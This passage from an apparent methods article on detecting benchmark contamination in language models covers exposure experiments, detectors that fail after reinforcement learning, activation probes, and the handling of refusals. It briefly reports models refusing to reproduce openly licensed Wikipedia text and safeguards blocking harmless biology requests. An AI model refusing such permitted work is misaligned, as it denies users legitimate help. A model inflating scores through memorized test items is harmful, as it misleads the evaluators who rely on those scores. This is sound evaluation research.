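Because both scores come from the same task, differences in difficulty cancel out. Both adapters also received the same amount of training, so extra training cannot explain the result.

Singh made 2,048 tasks and tested two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Each adapter processed every answer 64 times during training, in two formats. The table's last two columns give the gain when Singh reworded the tasks and when he or she renamed the database columns or data fields. All gains are in percentage points.

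| Model and tasks | Score without exposure | Score with exposure | Gain | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four values. With exposure, they improved slightly in every case. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't recall the answer, the largest gain corresponds to recalling about 14% of the answers and the smallest to about 4%. A model can therefore be exposed to an answer dozens of times and still not use it.

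Rewording reduced the average gain only from 6.33 points to 6.28, so someone who compared just the original and reworded scores would have found almost no sign of exposure. Renaming the fields reduced the average gain to 4.05 points.

One reason may be that each task kept its key in all three versions. The model could use the key to recall the answer even when everything else looked different. A protocol's title or an unusual strain name could also help a model recall the protocol. An evaluator who rewords a protocol's steps should therefore replace such names too, if the procedure still makes sense without them.

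A developer could run a similar experiment on protocols by training one adapter on half of a benchmark's source protocols and another on the rest. This would estimate how many points a model gains from having seen the source, which matters more for a capability evaluation than whether the source was in the training data.

Singh's figures don't carry over to protocols. The models in that experiment could not work out any of the answers, whereas a model can often work out a missing reagent or temperature in a protocol. If it already gets 70% of the questions right, exposure can add at most 30 points. Singh also notes that the experiment measures the effect of deliberate training after pretraining, not of text that a model happens to see on the web. The gain differed more than threefold between the four combinations of model and task, so an evaluator cannot subtract a gain measured on one model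 from another model's score.

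## How later training and refusals hide memorized text

Singh tested the models soon after training them on the answers. A protocol on the web usually enters a model's training much earlier, and the developer then trains the model on a lot of other material. This later training can weaken the traces that tests look for and still leave the model with a higher score. A chat model may also refuse to write the text. A negative result on a current model is therefore weak evidence that it never saw a protocol.

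### Detection before and after reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. After pretraining, they usually go through two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on written example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely, such as those with a correct final number.

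Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied contamination both during the training that turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model and during a final round of fine-tuning on a finished reasoning model. They used six sets of mathematics and science questions and randomly chose half of each set for training, so members and non-members had the same source and style, unlike in many earlier studies.

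They tried ten detectors from four families. Generation-based detectors examine the model's output, for example to see whether it completes a question word for word. Perturbation-based detectors compare a text with slightly altered versions. Reference-based detectors compare the model's probabilities with another model's, and reference-free detectors, such as average loss and Min-K%, use only the model's own. The table gives the AUC for five of the ten. The first two columns are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the last column is an average over four reasoning models.

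| Detector | After contaminated fine-tuning | After further reinforcement learning | Contamination as the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word completion (generation) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Neighbour comparison (perturbation) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LiRA (reference-based) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average loss (reference-free) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Max-K% (reference-free) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

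The reinforcement learning in the second column used only clean questions, but the detectors that had worked became much weaker. In a longer run of 156 training steps, the reference-free detectors fell to about chance. Wang and colleagues note that developers of some open reasoning models train for far longer.

The benefit of contamination mostly remained after reinforcement learning. The contaminated model answered 45.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.5% for a model that went through the same stages without the test questions.

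Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker detection to clipping, a rule that many reinforcement learning methods use to keep training stable by limiting the influence of unusual answers. They argue that clipping lets the model's confidence grow faster on unseen questions, where it has more room to improve, so the gap between seen and unseen questions shrinks. Their mathematical argument relies on simplifying assumptions, but in an experiment that supports it, the AUC of average loss stayed at 0.73 without clipping. Forgetting doesn't explain the weaker detection, because further fine-tuning on clean examples did not hide the contamination.

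Word-for-word completion was close to chance even before reinforcement learning, probably because fine-tuning usually trains a model to write the answer and not the question. A model trained on the answers to a protocol benchmark might likewise name the step with the error from memory but be unable to complete the text of the question.

### Contamination at the end of training

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on test questions with full chains of thought, the models' average scores rose by 3 to 12 percentage points. Detection was poor from the start, and no detector averaged above 0.60 across the four models.

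The models' confidence had risen about as much on the unseen half of each benchmark as on the half used for training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned ways of solving such problems and did not simply memorize particular solutions. The detectors also had to work without the chains of thought used in training, which developers rarely publish.

For protocols, the gap between seen and unseen text could be even smaller. Two *E. coli* protocols share more wording than two olympiad problems, so training on one probably raises a model's confidence on the other. That training would not help the model predict arbitrary values, such as the 9 days in step 10 of the glycerol protocol. Tests that focus on such values may therefore lose less accuracy after later training than tests that average over a whole text, although nobody seems to have checked this.

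Test questions can also enter the training data during reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that perplexity-based tests have little to detect in this case, because reinforcement learning rewards correct results instead of training the model to imitate a reference text. Existing detectors performed close to chance. The researchers instead ask the model for an answer and then for a different solution, and compare how uncertain it was from token to token in each. If the two patterns are very similar, the model may be unable to depart from a solution path that was rewarded in training. This method raised the AUC by up to 30%.

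A routine protocol could cause false alarms on that test. There are few sensible ways to make a glycerol stock, so a model might give nearly the same steps twice without having trained on the question.

### Forgetting during long training

Models can also lose what they learned from a text as they train on new data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this by inserting benchmark questions into training data up to 144 times. They expressed training length in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 2.5 billion tokens for their model with 124 million parameters.

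The researchers inserted the questions while the model was training on its second multiple of the Chinchilla amount of data. After one further multiple of clean data, the model still did better on all the repeated questions than on ones it had never seen. After five, the advantage was gone, even for questions repeated 144 times. Many current models train for longer than that, including OLMo-7B, which trained on 17.5 times its Chinchilla amount.

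Bordt and colleagues also added four benchmarks, four times each, to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B. Accuracy on the benchmarks rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, though about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

If a model has forgotten a protocol, a negative memorization test is correct, even though the protocol was in the training data. An evaluator who only wants to know whether memorization inflated a score can accept that result. But lower benchmark accuracy doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the protocol completely.

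Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that later training can bring back the advantage a model gained from seeing test questions. They continued pretraining four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (programming). By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same.

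They then trained both versions further on material without the test questions. After either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the contaminated versions regained an advantage, which was more than 2 percentage points in almost every case and about 4 at most. The advantage was limited to the contaminated benchmarks after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning a smaller one also appeared on similar benchmarks that the models had not seen.

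These gaps are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at 50% accuracy the margin of error on a difference between two models is nearly 4 points by Kocyigit and Yildirim's formula. The formula leaves out variation between training runs. The main evidence is that the same pattern appears across several models and both subjects.

The result is compatible with that of Bordt and colleagues, because the models had less time to forget. The 23 billion clean tokens are about 0.3 to 2.3 times the Chinchilla amount, depending on the model, well short of five times that amount. It is unknown whether an advantage can return after much longer training.

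Protocols differ from benchmark questions in ways that could matter here. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training, and the forks and mirrored copies of a popular protocol would often be spread this way. They also warn that models may forget unique strings differently from benchmark questions, and an arbitrary pair of numbers such as 9 days and 40 colonies is closer to a unique string.

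An evaluator with access to several versions of a model should test all of them. Post-training and distillation can hide word-for-word recall, so the base version is the better place to look for it. But Kocyigit and Yildirim's results show that the score advantage can be larger in the post-trained version. Wang and colleagues ask developers to release more intermediate checkpoints for this purpose.

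### Detectors that read a model's layers

Even if later training changes what a model writes, its internal calculations might still show that it was trained on a text. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the model's weights can read these activations.

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines a model's activations just before it writes a numerical answer. The method converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9, then records how concentrated these are and how they change from layer to layer. A small neural network uses this pattern to classify the question as contaminated or clean. On contaminated questions, the models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers.

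For Qwen2.5-7B, the detector flagged 95.6% of the contaminated questions and 5.6% of the clean ones. After rewording, it still flagged 63.1% of the contaminated questions, while a completion test flagged only 16.7%. After translation into French, the detector's rate fell to 20.0%.

The two groups of questions differed in more than contamination. The contaminated ones came from MATH-500 and AIME competitions up to 2024, and He and colleagues kept only those the model could complete exactly. The clean ones came from AIME 2025 and two other sets. The detector could have learned to recognize a question's source or difficulty instead of contamination, since a model may also settle early on the answer to an easy question.

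He and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by using the same questions before and after exposure. They fine-tuned a model on the questions for 32 passes and kept the detector fixed. In the strongest version, the share of questions the model reproduced exactly rose from 17.8% to 78.5%, and the share the detector flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%. The detector responds to exposure, but it missed many questions that the model could recite.

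In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) use activations to look for contamination from reinforcement learning. They remove key information from a question, reword it, and measure how much the activations change compared with those for similar questions. Their best AUC with this score was 0.80. But for each model they compared only 30 training problems with 30 from AIME 2026, so differences in source and date could account for part of the result.

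### Controlling for topic and style

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a stricter test. A simple classifier, called a probe, learns to separate suspect items from unseen reference items by their activations. The probe uses only activations from before the answer, because otherwise it could succeed just by detecting that the model answers one set better.

Braun tests whether a separate classifier can tell the sets apart without using the model under test. The classifier uses features such as short character sequences, length, the share of digits and the probabilities from an unrelated model. If it succeeds, Braun draws no conclusion about contamination.

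If it fails, the test examines how the probe's accuracy changes across layers. Small style differences can also cause these changes. To correct for this, Braun splits the unseen reference items into two groups that differ in style about as much as the original sets do, measures the probe's accuracy on them at each layer, and subtracts it from the accuracy on the original sets.

On WikiMIA, the text-only classifier reached an accuracy of about 0.86, so Braun gave no verdict. On well-matched passages from the Pile, it scored 0.49 to 0.52, and the probe detected no sign of memorization in two small Pythia models. Braun then tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Other researchers had deliberately trained it on randomly selected questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, inserting the questions either 7 or 50 times.

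Only one of four tests on that model gave a low p-value, 0.0075, and it was for 7 copies, not 50. When Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the subtracted baseline, that p-value rose to 0.0745. The controlled test therefore failed to detect even 50 copies. Braun points out that a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the activations may still contain a trace.

For protocols, this control would prevent some false alarms. If older protocols had more boilerplate than new ones, the text-only classifier could probably distinguish the two sets, and the evaluator would learn that they are unsuitable. The classifier might fail if the sets used similar words but one contained more steps that are common on the web. Probabilities from an unrelated model should help detect this difference, because common steps are easy for any model to predict. An evaluator could also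 split the reference protocols by their share of boilerplate when estimating the baseline.

The control doesn't correct for boilerplate that appears in both sets. A standard step would produce nearly the same activations in a protocol the model trained on as in a new one, and much of the text would therefore add no signal. An evaluator could instead read the activations just before an arbitrary value, but Braun's method compares sets of hundreds of items and can't reliably classify a single protocol.

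LogitTrace has no such control. A model would probably settle early on the "3" of "37 °C" in step 3 whether or not it had memorized the page, so the detector could flag ordinary laboratory knowledge as memorized text.

### Counting refusals separately

A refusal gives no evidence about what a model memorized, so a test that scores refusals as failed completions will undercount memorization.

Models often refuse requests for published text. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own certainty, most refusals came on questions that required looking up words in a text, and most of those refusals were about copyright. The refusals came mainly from OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5, while Anthropic's models and later Gemini models almost never refused. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT models sometimes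 declined to repeat Wikipedia text because of its length or copyright, although its licence allows copying. A model may therefore refuse to reproduce a protocol even if the protocol has an open licence.

Models may also refuse to discuss some areas of biology. A safeguard against dangerous work could occasionally block harmless requests, probably more often for some organisms and techniques than for others.

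Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 published protocols, fails on 50 and refuses 30. Scoring the refusals as failures gives a completion rate of 20%, and leaving them out gives 29%. If the model had answered every time, the rate could have been from 20% to 50%. The evaluator should report all three counts and this range.

Leaving refusals out can also make comparisons unfair. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 refusals among 32,640 responses, all from four Claude models. It counts them as failures because a simulator that refuses is useless, but lists them separately. It also warns that success rates without the refusals depend on which items each model answered. Similarly, if a model refuses 30 published protocols but only 5 new ones, the new protocols are no longer a fair control for the published ones that remain.

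Evaluators can find most refusals automatically by searching for typical phrases, but the search can also flag answers that aren't refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked one set of 67 flagged responses by hand and confirmed 63 as refusals. All 54 responses that began with a refusal phrase were refusals, and the four errors were long answers with such a phrase in the middle. A protocol that ends with "I can't confirm the storage time for your strain" could be mistaken for a refusal in the same way, so a person should read any flagged answer that also contains laboratory steps.
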